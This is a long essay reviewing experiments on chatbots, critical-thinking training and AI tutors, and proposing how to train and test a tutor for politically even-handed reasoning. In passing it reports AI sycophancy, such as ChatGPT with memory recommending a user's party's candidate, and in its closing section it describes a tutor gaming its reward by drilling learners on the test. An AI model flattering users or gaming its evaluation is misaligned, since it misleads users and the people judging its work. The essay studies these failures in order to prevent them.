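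That writer wanted to strengthen the essay. Late users' most common reason for using the chatbot was reassurance (31%), while only 21% mainly used it to organise the pros and cons. So the chatbot probably produced some of the balance without users seeking it, by listing both sides when they asked a plain question. A more sycophantic chatbot might have reassured them and left out the other side.

The myside score does not depend on what writers believed beforehand. Zhi and colleagues chose a task on which participants would have no existing opinion, so they measured one-sided writing rather than motivated reasoning. A council member who had always hated the company and one whom the documents had persuaded would both score 5 if they gave five arguments against the deal and none for it. An equal number of arguments on each side gets the best score, even if the evidence favours one side. A writer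 can also add an opposing argument without giving it any weight, so a lower score doesn't show that late users judged the offer more fairly.

### Training and ChatGPT at Bocconi University

The late users relied on a chatbot to tell them what they had left out. Training might help people notice such gaps themselves. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does when ChatGPT is also available. The participants were 1,053 first-year students of economics, management and finance at Bocconi University in Milan.

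The researchers assigned whole classes to four groups. Three classes got the training, three got access to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), four got both and three got neither. Students then had up to 45 minutes to write about 180 words of advice on how the university could get more alumni to notice and buy its branded merchandise.

The training was a short game with 12 two-option questions about policies in an imaginary city. It taught students to set out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each link should hold, and say when a claim would be wrong. Each part began with worked examples, and students got an explanation after every answer. The other students answered the same questions without lessons or feedback.

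Twenty master's students rated the advice from 1 to 5 on how well it would raise awareness and use of the merchandise, without knowing which group each answer came from. Three of them rated each answer. The language model GPT-5 scored the reasoning, also from 1 to 5. The table shows how each group differed from students who had neither the training nor ChatGPT.

| Measure | Training only | ChatGPT only | Both |
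|---|---|---|---|
| Mark from the human raters | −0.11 | +0.86 | +0.83 |
| Clear chain of cause and effect | +0.07 | +0.21 | +0.52 |
| Explains why the plan would work | +0.24 | −0.01 | +0.36 |
| Says when the plan would fail | +0.87 | +0.03 | +1.10 |
| Number of ideas | +0.35 | +2.25 | +3.29 |

ChatGPT raised students' marks a great deal compared with the average of about 2.1 among students who had neither ChatGPT nor training. It also brought their advice closer to what three experts recommended. Critical-thinking training did not raise marks, but it increased the variety of ideas within each answer and the differences between students' answers by about half a standard deviation each. ChatGPT had little effect on variety and did not cancel the effect of the training.

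The interaction is how much the combination adds beyond the sum of the two separate effects. For a clear chain of cause and effect, the separate effects add up to 0.29, but students with both improved by 0.52, so the interaction is 0.23. The interactions for explaining why a plan would work and for saying when it would fail were also positive, but smaller. For the human raters' marks, the interaction was too small to distinguish from zero.

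These estimates are probably less certain than they look. Students in a class shared a room, a teacher and a treatment, and there were only 13 classes. The analysis divided students into 50 groups by class, school background and native language. Treating these groups as independent can make chance differences between classes look like effects of the treatment.

### Criticising one's own plan

The largest effect of training was that students who had played the game were more likely to say when their own recommendation would fail, for example by noting that expensive products might not suit recent graduates. This effect is also the most relevant to fairness, because the students were looking for the limits of their own argument, as Babcock's negotiators did when they listed the weaknesses in their case.

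Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that people still use a skill they have learned when a capable tool is available. But just before the task, trained students saw a message telling them to remember the skills from the game. The trial therefore shows that students can use a new skill alongside ChatGPT minutes after learning it, when reminded, but not that they would think to use it a month later or on an argument they wanted to win.

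The marking scheme may even have discouraged people from saying when a plan would fail. Among otherwise similar answers, each extra point for doing so was associated with a mark 0.11 to 0.16 lower. The raters were looking for ways to reach customers and make buying easier, and in 180 words a sentence about the plan's limits takes the place of another idea. Renda's article for Bocconi, *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, describes this as a problem with how universities and companies assess people. If admitting weaknesses lowers their marks, students may soon stop doing it, even when their teacher wants them to question their own side.

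### OpenAI's part in the trial

The trial came from a collaboration between Bocconi and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The trial's public registration, *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Asirvatham, 2025), lists four investigators from OpenAI. Two of the finished paper's authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, a third worked on the study while employed there, and a fourth was a paid contractor. OpenAI's models also scored the reasoning and identified the ideas in each answer. A model might favour text that a related model helped to write, but ChatGPT's largest benefit was in the marks, which people gave.

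OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) says that ChatGPT and training improved students' work in complementary ways, but it also says that trained students got no higher marks. Asirvatham and colleagues go further in the abstract of a discussion-paper version, writing that neither treatment harmed any outcome. In the August paper, however, training alone lowered marks by a small but statistically significant 0.11 points in the main analysis.

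None of the trial's outcomes concerned contested beliefs. The registration lists the marks, similarity to expert advice, the reasoning scores, the novelty and feasibility of the plans, how students spent their time, and their attitudes to AI. The game came closest to politics, with its policies for an imaginary city, but nobody recorded whether students liked those policies. The trial therefore can't show whether trained students would look as hard for the limits of a policy they supported as for the limits of one they opposed.

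### A system that questions the user's reasons

In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) built a system that examines the user's argument without being asked. To test it, they showed users eight facts about a house in Ames, Iowa, and asked them to predict whether it had sold for a low, medium or high price. Users also had to say which facts they were relying on and how confident they were.

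The system uses a statistical model that has learned from past sales. If *y* is the user's prediction and *x* is the set of facts she relied on, the model first calculates *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability that she is right given only those facts. It then adds a fact she left out, *f*, and calculates the change:

*P*(*y* | *x*, *f*) − *P*(*y* | *x*)

For example, a user might predict a high price for a house because of its living area and overall condition. From those two facts alone, the model calculates a 67% chance of a high price. Adding that the house has three bedrooms raises this by 11 percentage points, so the system suggests that the user consider the bedrooms. It suggests any omitted fact that would change the probability by more than four percentage points in either direction.

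The system also removes each fact she used, one at a time. If her prediction looks more likely without a fact, the system asks whether that fact supports her prediction. Lastly, it presents the strongest case for a different price. At each stage, it asks how her confidence would change, then gives the model's figure and shows what past sales suggest. It never reveals the model's own prediction.

Unlike listing weaknesses in one's own case, this method can reveal missing support as well as missing objections, so in principle it is less likely to make someone who was already being fair too critical of their own position.

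### Less reliance on the AI, more effort

Tian and colleagues randomly assigned 402 people to one of four groups. One group had no AI, one saw the model's prediction with an explanation, one saw evidence for and against each price, and one had the system that questioned their reasons. The three groups with AI help predicted five prices alone, then ten with help, then five more alone.

The model was wrong about two of the ten houses in the middle stage. People who saw its predictions ended up agreeing with it on 67% of the houses it got wrong, compared with 54% for people whose reasons the system questioned. Tian and colleagues call this over-reliance. But when the model was right, the second group disagreed with it more often (28% against 20%), which is under-reliance.

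For every ten houses, people whose reasons the system questioned shared about 0.25 fewer of the model's mistakes but missed about 0.6 more of its correct answers. The second difference matters more because the model was right four times as often as it was wrong. The accuracy of people whose reasons were questioned did not differ significantly from that of any other group, including people with no AI. People who saw the model's predictions, or the evidence for and against each price, did significantly better than people with no AI.

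The questioning may not have caused the reduction in over-reliance, because people in that group never saw the model's predictions and so could not copy a wrong one. People who saw evidence for and against each price didn't see the predictions either, so they are a fairer comparison. Over-reliance did not differ significantly between those two groups.

Participants also found the questioning more mentally demanding, rating it 3.89 out of 5, compared with 3.33 for those who saw predictions and 3.29 for those with no AI. When asked which they would prefer, 75 of 102 chose plain predictions and 22 chose the questioning. Some complained of too much information, and one said the questioning had made them doubt their answers more. Those who liked it said it made them think for themselves first.

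The system did not significantly improve the predictions people later made without help, so there is no evidence that it taught them anything about house prices. Tian and colleagues did not test critical thinking directly. Participants who used the system were more likely than those with no AI to say they had looked for evidence against their own views, but the system had just shown them such evidence.

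### Who benefited

The questioning led to less over-reliance than seeing predictions did among people who knew at least something about the housing market, people with a degree, and people who described themselves as very familiar with AI. It made no clear difference for the others. Tian and colleagues suggest that educated and knowledgeable users found the probabilities easier to follow, while those very familiar with AI had the most to gain because they trusted its predictions too readily.

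People very familiar with AI were also the only ones who showed signs of making better decisions. They did significantly better with the questioning than similar people with no AI when the three price bands were weighted equally, but largely because that comparison group did unusually badly. Each group had only about 22 people, and Tian and colleagues compared many subgroups on many measures, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

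Knowledgeable people seemed to gain more from having their reasons questioned, which is mildly encouraging. Given the sophistication effect, we would expect the opposite, but this is a weak test of it because participants had no reason to hope that a stranger's house had sold for a high price.

### Coming in after the user has decided

| Experiment | When the AI came in | Whose argument it examined | User's stake in the answer |
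|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi and colleagues | At the start, throughout, at the end or never | Whatever the writer asked about | None, as the dispute was made up |
| Asirvatham and colleagues | During the writing, after any training | Whatever the student asked about | None beyond doing the task well |
| Tian and colleagues | After the user had given an answer and reasons | The user's own | A $1 bonus for accuracy, whatever the answer |

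In two of these experiments, some people had to commit themselves before getting any help. This seems to have benefited the late users, who had no stake in the answer, because they read the documents themselves and still had time to add what they had missed. For someone with a stake, those first twenty minutes alone could be harmful. Little and Nunnari's participants, like the negotiators, were more one-sided when they knew their side before reading the evidence.

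If the café owner spends twenty minutes on the high-street question before she can use a chatbot, she will probably look for flaws in the opposing arguments. When the chatbot then lists the pros and cons, she will have an objection ready for most of the cons. If she had seen the list first, she would at least have read both sides before preparing a defence. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants stated their leaning first, and a short chat still weakened it. Their decisions mostly had low stakes, though, so the best time to bring in a chatbot may be different for people who care about the answer.

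Late access also leaves people free to avoid criticism, and many of the late users asked for reassurance. Tian's system doesn't give users that choice, but most of them would have preferred a plain prediction, even though the system criticised only their view of a house price. People are likely to find criticism of their politics more unpleasant.

They might also accept its criticisms selectively. If Tian's users were estimating the value of their own homes before selling them, a seller might readily add the third bedroom to her reasons for a high price but find grounds to ignore the age of the house. Measures of over-reliance and under-reliance would not reveal this, because they compare her answer with the model's without accounting for the answer she hoped for.

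## How to train and test a tutor for even-handed reasoning

To detect whether a homeowner accepts only the criticisms that raise her estimate, a researcher has to know which answer she hopes for and compare how she treats criticisms that would raise it with how she treats those that would lower it. Researchers have tried most parts of such a test separately, but apparently nobody has combined them in a trial of an AI tutor.

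### Four rates and a gap

Suppose a learner sorts arguments about a political issue into sound and flawed, and the researcher already knows which are which. Let *F* be the share of flawed arguments she rejects and *S* the share of sound ones she rejects, each measured separately for the opposing side and her own. Her gap is the sum of two differences:

gap = (*F* opposing − *F* own) + (*S* opposing − *S* own)

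The table shows made-up results for a learner before and after a course.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed opposing arguments rejected | 50% | 80% |
| Flawed own-side arguments rejected | 50% | 60% |
| Sound opposing arguments rejected | 20% | 30% |
| Sound own-side arguments rejected | 20% | 10% |
| Average accuracy | 65% | 75% |
| Gap | 0 points | 40 points |

After the course, she correctly judges 80% of the other side's flawed arguments and 60% of her own side's. For sound arguments, the figures are 70% and 90%. Her average accuracy is 75%, and the gap between the two sides totals 40 points, 20 from the flawed arguments and 20 from the sound ones. If each side has ten flawed and ten sound arguments, she accepted 13 from each side before the course and now accepts 13 from her own side and 9 from the other. If each accepted argument doubles the odds in favor of its side, she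 ends at 16 to 1 (about 94%) in favor of her own side when she should be at even odds.

She tends to err by rejecting good arguments from the opposing side and accepting bad ones from her own. Comparing her accuracy on the two sides would not reveal this, because she gets 75% right on both.

The gap can also miss selective scrutiny. Suppose she reads opposing arguments more carefully, so that she rejects 80% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones, compared with 60% and 30% on her own side. The two differences cancel and her gap is zero, so researchers should report all four rates.

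A gap doesn't prove motivated reasoning, because honest differences in prior belief can also produce one. But if people are assigned to the course at random, the two groups should start with similar beliefs, so a wider gap among those who took it would be an effect of the course.

### Fairness and general distrust

A course can also make people more suspicious of everything. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of two browser games and found signs of this. In *Bad News*, players spend about 15 minutes gathering followers by spreading fake news, and so learn six manipulative techniques. *Go Viral!* takes about five minutes and deals with COVID-19. Earlier researchers had mostly compared players' average ratings of news items before and after a game, and concluded that the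 games helped people detect fake news.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham separated discrimination from response bias, which such averages combine. Discrimination is the ability to tell true items from fake ones, measured on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Response bias is a general tendency to answer "true" or "fake", measured from −1 to 1, where positive values mean a leaning towards "fake".

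| Group | Discrimination, before and after | Response bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 13,564 players | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 96 players | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Comparison group for those 96 (102 people) | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!*, 151 players | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| Comparison group for those 151 (235 people) | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

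In all three groups of players, the tendency to call news false rose more clearly than the ability to tell true news from fake. The *Go Viral!* players got better at telling them apart, but people who had not played improved nearly as much. The largest study had no comparison group, and its players rated the same five items twice. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games mainly led people to call more news false, whether or not it was.

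Their index of bias can also be calculated for each side of a political issue. If *H* is the share of sound arguments a learner accepts and *A* the share of flawed ones she accepts, it is

((1 − *H*)(1 − *A*) − *HA*) / ((1 − *H*)(1 − *A*) + *HA*)

The learner in the example starts at −0.60 on both sides, so she tends to accept arguments from either. After the course, she is at +0.26 for opposing arguments and −0.71 for her own side's. She has become much more distrustful of the other side and slightly more trusting of her own. Pooling the two sides gives −0.26, which hides this difference and looks like a mild rise in general distrust.

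Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024), in *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups*, report that a game made people less likely to fall for misinformation from publishers on their own side of politics. Those people's judgments of the other side's publishers, and of true stories from both sides, matter just as much for any claim that the game made them fairer.

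Feedback may reduce general distrust. *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) found that players of inoculation games became better at telling true from false when the games included feedback exercises. A reasoning tutor could likewise tell learners when they have rejected a sound argument. LFTutor can't do this because it uses only flawed arguments.

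### A randomised trial

The trial would recruit people from both sides of several issues they care about and record their views some weeks beforehand. Velez and Liu let participants name their own issues, which guarantees that the issues matter to them but makes it harder to prepare the arguments in advance. Asking people to choose from a list of twenty issues would be a reasonable compromise.

Each argument needs a matching version with the opposite conclusion. For example, one version might be that shop sales rose in nine towns that closed their high streets to cars, so closures help shops. The other would be that sales fell in nine such towns, so closures hurt shops. Both have the same flaw, since they include no comparison with towns that stayed open to cars. Each participant sees only one version, chosen at random, and every version supports some participants' views and contradicts others'.

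Researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of three groups. The first gets an ordinary AI tutor that teaches fallacies. The second gets the same tutor, but whenever learners criticise an opposing argument, they must also look for the same fault in an argument from their own side, which is a form of considering the opposite. The third spends the same amount of time learning about something unrelated. Comparing the first group with the third would show whether fallacy lessons widen the gap, and comparing the second with the first would show whether the added exercise narrows it.

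Learners would take the main test several weeks after the tutoring, without AI. If they could still use the tutor, their results could reflect its skill rather than their own. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in later exams without it. The delay also matters because the benefits of misinformation games fade quickly unless people do something to strengthen their memory.

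The test also needs a part where participants choose which arguments to check. They could see twenty arguments, ten on each side, and submit any eight to an impartial chatbot before giving their opinion. Someone who judges fairly when told to judge every argument may still pick seven of the eight from the side they oppose.

A trial like this has to be large. Suppose each person judges ten arguments of each of the four kinds. Even if everyone had the same underlying rates, the measured gap would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 29 points. If people's true gaps also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the total standard deviation is about 35. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16*σ*²/*δ*² people, where *σ* is the total standard deviation and *δ* is the difference the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting. Detecting a 10-point difference in the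 gap requires about 200 people per group, and detecting a 5-point difference requires nearly 800.

Accuracy is much easier to measure than the gap because it averages the four rates instead of adding and subtracting them, so chance affects it only a quarter as much. A trial can therefore be large enough to show that a course works but far too small to show whether it is fair. With two groups of 58, the size of Hruschka and Appel's, a researcher could reliably detect a change in the gap only if it were at least about 18 points.

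| Part of the trial | Closest precedent |
|---|---|
| Random assignment to a fallacy lesson, with a later test | Hruschka and Appel, without results by political side |
| The same evidence with either conclusion | Kahan and colleagues, with tables of numbers |
| Sound and flawed arguments for both sides, after a lesson | Gampa and colleagues, without an untrained group |
| Issues that participants chose | Velez and Liu, without any lesson |
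| Free choice of what to read | Taber and Lodge, without a chatbot |
| Effect of an AI tutor on the gap | Apparently none |

### Stating the other side's case

Judging arguments fairly is easier for people who know what the other side thinks. The ideological Turing test measures this knowledge by how well people can state their opponents' views in a way that the opponents would accept as their own. In the trial, someone who favours rent control would write 150 words against it. Real opponents of rent control would then read that statement, mixed in with statements by people who share their view, and say which they think are genuine.

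A learner's pass rate is hard to interpret without the pass rate for genuine statements. If judges accept only 80% of the genuine statements, a learner whose statements pass 70% of the time has done very well. Learners should also write a statement for their own side, so that good writing isn't mistaken for fair-mindedness.

A high score would show understanding, but someone can understand a view without wanting to be fair, as Mitchell's swindler illustrates. A learner could describe the case against rent control perfectly and still reject every argument in it. The test is best used alongside the gap, and without access to a chatbot, which could write the statement for her.

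### Simulated students

Recruiting 800 people per group is expensive, so developers will be tempted to test their tutors on language models playing students, as LFTutor's developers did. Pate and colleagues give reason to doubt that such students would respond to teaching as people do. They repeated four experiments, which had 8,558 human participants and covered topics such as fracking, oil drilling and tax cuts, by giving ten models the same information and instructions. They then compared how the average answers of models and people varied across conditions.

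No model showed a strong correlation with people in any of the four experiments. The models' average correlations across the experiments they each completed ranged from −0.08 to 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Only three of the ten models gave enough answers to be compared in all four, because the others often declined to give an opinion.

The models' opinions also followed their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did. In the two experiments that measured both, the correlation was 0.79 and 0.90 for people, and at most 0.77 and 0.66 for any model. A simulated student may therefore rate an argument as weak and be swayed by it anyway. Pate and colleagues gave the models demographic details for one experiment, but this did not make them behave like people.

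Dash's models showed a partisan pattern when given political personas. So a developer could probably make a simulated student that reads gun-control data in a partisan way, but that would not show how the student's bias changes after a lesson. The developer could check whether simulated students reproduce the known effects of teaching on people. Among Babcock's negotiators, a warning about bias had no effect, while listing the weaknesses in their own case appeared to help a great deal. So a simulated student that becomes fair after only a warning would be a poor substitute for a person.

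The models in this research date from late 2023 to early 2026, and newer ones may simulate students more realistically. Even poor simulations are useful, because a developer can have a left-wing and a right-wing simulated student make the same mistake and check whether the tutor corrects both equally firmly. This tests the tutor's behaviour, so the students do not need to be very realistic.

### Testing the tutor for even-handedness

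AI companies already run similar tests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes Paired Prompts, a method in which a model gets two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending Republican healthcare policy. Another model then grades whether the two answers are similarly detailed, engaged and well supported. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

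Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge as well as one of the models being tested, but its judgments matched GPT-5's on 92% of a sample of pairs. Human raters in a similar exercise agreed with one another on only 85%. The judges sometimes applied different standards of fairness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

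Newer models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site, reports Anthropic's latest even-handedness score as 99% for three Claude models. The site also ran its own test of 36 mirrored prompt pairs, and an outside judge passed two of those models on 34 to 36 pairs. Even a 36 out of 36 result would be compatible with a true pass rate of about 92%.

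OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal wording to charged conservative wording. A model grades the answers for five faults, including user escalation (amplifying the political stance in the question, much as a sycophantic tutor would) and asymmetric coverage (leaving out legitimate views). OpenAI's models did well on neutral questions and showed moderate bias on emotional ones. Strongly worded liberal questions biased their answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

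A model can also be moderate without being even-handed. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Five of the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. But a tutor with centrist opinions could go easier on bad arguments from one side.

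The more direct test of a tutor is to give it the matched arguments from the trial and calculate its own four rates. It should find the missing comparison equally often whether the towns' takings rose or fell. The developer can then repeat the test twice, once after telling the tutor which answer the user hopes for, to detect sycophancy, and once with the user objecting to every criticism, to detect excessive yielding. If some of the objections are correct, a tutor that never yields would also fail.

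These tests should cover the tutor's memory of its user. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Princeton-based Algorithms+Elections Project, reports a test in which 160 Americans asked political questions through their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterm elections, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party. In one case, a Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked about Michigan's Senate race. ChatGPT gave a neutral answer with memory off but recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on.

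Such recommendations were very rare (2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote), and the average shift was tiny. The analysis is also preliminary. But a tutor might work with the same learner for a year, and a developer who tested it only on new conversations would miss the shift.

### Tools that check everything

A tutor that passes all these tests can still only criticise what people bring to it. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could prepare for advanced AI, proposes a tool that would automatically check web pages as people read them. This "rhetoric highlighting" would underline fallacies, loaded language, selective quotation and misrepresented sources, and explain each in one line. The tool would break the text into claims, look up the works cited, run classifiers for different faults and flag only the serious problems.

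If the café owner had this tool, it would mark the flaws in her own side's arguments whether or not she wanted to look for them. A version for writers would do the same for her drafts. But she could still dismiss the flags she disliked, and Forethought's design lets users hide whole categories of them. If most of the appeals to emotion come from her side, hiding that category would bring back much of the imbalance.

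Cost is another obstacle. Forethought assumes that a person reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences per page, and that the tool calls a model five times per sentence, using 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per call. That comes to 3 million tokens an hour, which would have cost between one dollar and a few hundred dollars at 2025 prices. Forethought therefore suggests starting with important or widely read texts, and lists classrooms among the possible first users. If a whole school shared a set of thirty marked-up articles, the cost per student would be very low.

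Forethought also proposes public tests of AI systems' "epistemic virtue", which includes being well calibrated, clear and resistant to sycophancy. Some would be flip tests, which keep a scenario the same but swap the ideology or organisation attached to a position, or the opinion the user seems to hold. The matched arguments above are flip tests of a tutor's criticism. Forethought expects few ordinary users to look up the results, but thinks journalists would, and that developers could train their models to do better on the tests.

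### Rewarding later fairness

Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if they earn a higher reward. If the reward is how much users like a response, the model may learn to flatter them. For a reasoning tutor, the reward could instead depend on how learners do weeks later:

reward = change in accuracy − *λ* × change in the size of the gap

Here *λ* sets how much unfairness counts against accuracy. The course in the first example raised accuracy by 10 points and widened the gap by 40. With *λ* at 0.5, its reward is 10 − 20, or −10. A duller course that raises accuracy by 6 points and widens the gap by 2 has a reward of 6 − 1, or 5. A developer who looked only at accuracy, or at how much learners enjoyed the lessons, might well pick the first course.

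Individual learners' gaps are too noisy to use as rewards. With 40 arguments each, even perfectly fair learners would show gaps averaging about 23 points in one direction or the other. A developer would have to average over hundreds of learners for each version of the tutor and wait weeks for the results. It would be more practical to train the tutor on automated flip tests first, then run trials with people to choose between a few finished versions.

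Part of this has been tried in mathematics. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) report a trial with 165 students in five British secondary schools. They used a model fine-tuned for teaching, and expert tutors checked its messages before students saw them. According to Oreopoulos and Low, students in these sessions did at least as well as those with human tutors alone. But maths students rarely want a particular answer to be true, and nobody seems to have trained a tutor to make learners reason more even-handedly.

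General-purpose chatbots may have had some training that discourages them from challenging people's views. Among the character traits that Anthropic lists as rewarded in its models since early 2024, one includes the belief that "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". That is sensible for a chatbot that millions of people consult about politics, since few of them asked for a lesson. But a tutor has to push learners somewhat, or it will leave their favourite arguments unchallenged. Learners should know when they sign up that the tutor will do this, and it should push people on both sides equally hard.

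### When one side has better evidence

A tutor trained this way doesn't have to treat every question as a tie, because the gap compares the rates at which a learner rejects arguments of similar quality on each side, not the number she rejects. If she rejects 80% of flawed arguments and 20% of sound ones on each side, her gap is zero, even if most of the flawed arguments are on the opposing side and she rightly ends up favouring her own.

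Paired prompts are more vulnerable to this objection. If a model writes one essay arguing that smoking causes lung cancer and another arguing that it doesn't, the essays cannot offer equally strong evidence unless the model invents or withholds some. Anthropic also asks its models to be factually accurate, and OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where there are several legitimate views. Somebody still has to decide which topics have several legitimate views, and people's answers will partly depend on their politics.

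The trial has a similar problem, because its organisers must decide which arguments are flawed. They could recruit judges from both sides and keep only the arguments that nearly all the judges agree about. This would make the results hard to dismiss as partisan, but it would remove the most disputed arguments, where bias may be worst. The organisers could also check their own judgment by adding some syllogisms and tables of figures, which have correct answers.

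### Whether people would use it

A fair tutor does no good if people avoid it. Most of Tian's participants said they preferred a plain prediction to a system that questioned them, and a large school trial suggests that people act on such preferences.

Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy that asks guiding questions and withholds answers. Their experiment ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy in compulsory sessions, with Khanmigo one click away. Those in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons.

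In the second year, 96% of the students sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the median student sent none on two-thirds of the days they practised, and used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Students' maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy practice without AI. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat the issue is that "most students don't use it" as a good tutor.

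Students sometimes use AI tutors even less. LA School Report describes a study of another AI tutoring programme in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the expected two half-hour sessions.

A trial of a reasoning tutor would be much weaker if few people used the tutor properly. Suppose it narrows the gap by 12 points among people who do, but they are only a third of those offered it. The average effect is then 4 points, and the trial needs about 1,200 people per group instead of about 140. Comparing only those who used it properly with the control group would not solve this, because people willing to have their politics questioned may have been fairer to begin with.

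Building the tutor into the exercise may help. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in one district. Results on a delayed test were most promising when AI help was part of a system that required students to master each exercise, although the gains were only marginally significant. A reasoning tutor could similarly require learners to examine one of their own side's arguments before moving on.

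In *Want Students to Think With AI?*, an opinion article about the Khanmigo trial, Kentz (2026) argues that teachers should go further and grade students' conversations with AI. He and a colleague tried this with 21 students in Switzerland, and 18 said afterwards that they had changed their approach to AI. Kentz acknowledges that the pilot had no control group. He also tried a Socratic tutor on his own coursework and found it boring. Grades might keep students talking to a tutor they would otherwise avoid, but they also give students a reason to appear more even-handed than they are.

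### Gaming the measure

A learner who rejects or accepts every argument has a gap of zero. If half the arguments are flawed, that learner is right only half the time, so a grade based on both accuracy and the gap would catch the problem. A student could also work out what the test measures and be hard on her own side until it is over. Or she might remain too hard on her own side afterwards, which would give her a negative gap. A class average can hide this because positive and negative gaps cancel.

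The delayed test would work better if students weren't told that it measures fairness and if it covered issues the lessons never mentioned. Researchers could also ask students to predict real events they care about, such as next year's crime figures, and pay them for accuracy using the Brier score. If the other side's arguments were good, a student who only pretended to take them seriously would then lose money by sticking to her old forecast.

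Tutors can also exploit a measure. A tutor rewarded for a small gap might teach learners to distrust everything, as the misinformation games seem to have done, or drill them on the wording of the test. Forethought suggests changing evaluation methods from time to time so that developers cannot simply optimise for one of them. For a reasoning tutor, that would mean new arguments and new issues each year, written by people who had no part in training the tutor.
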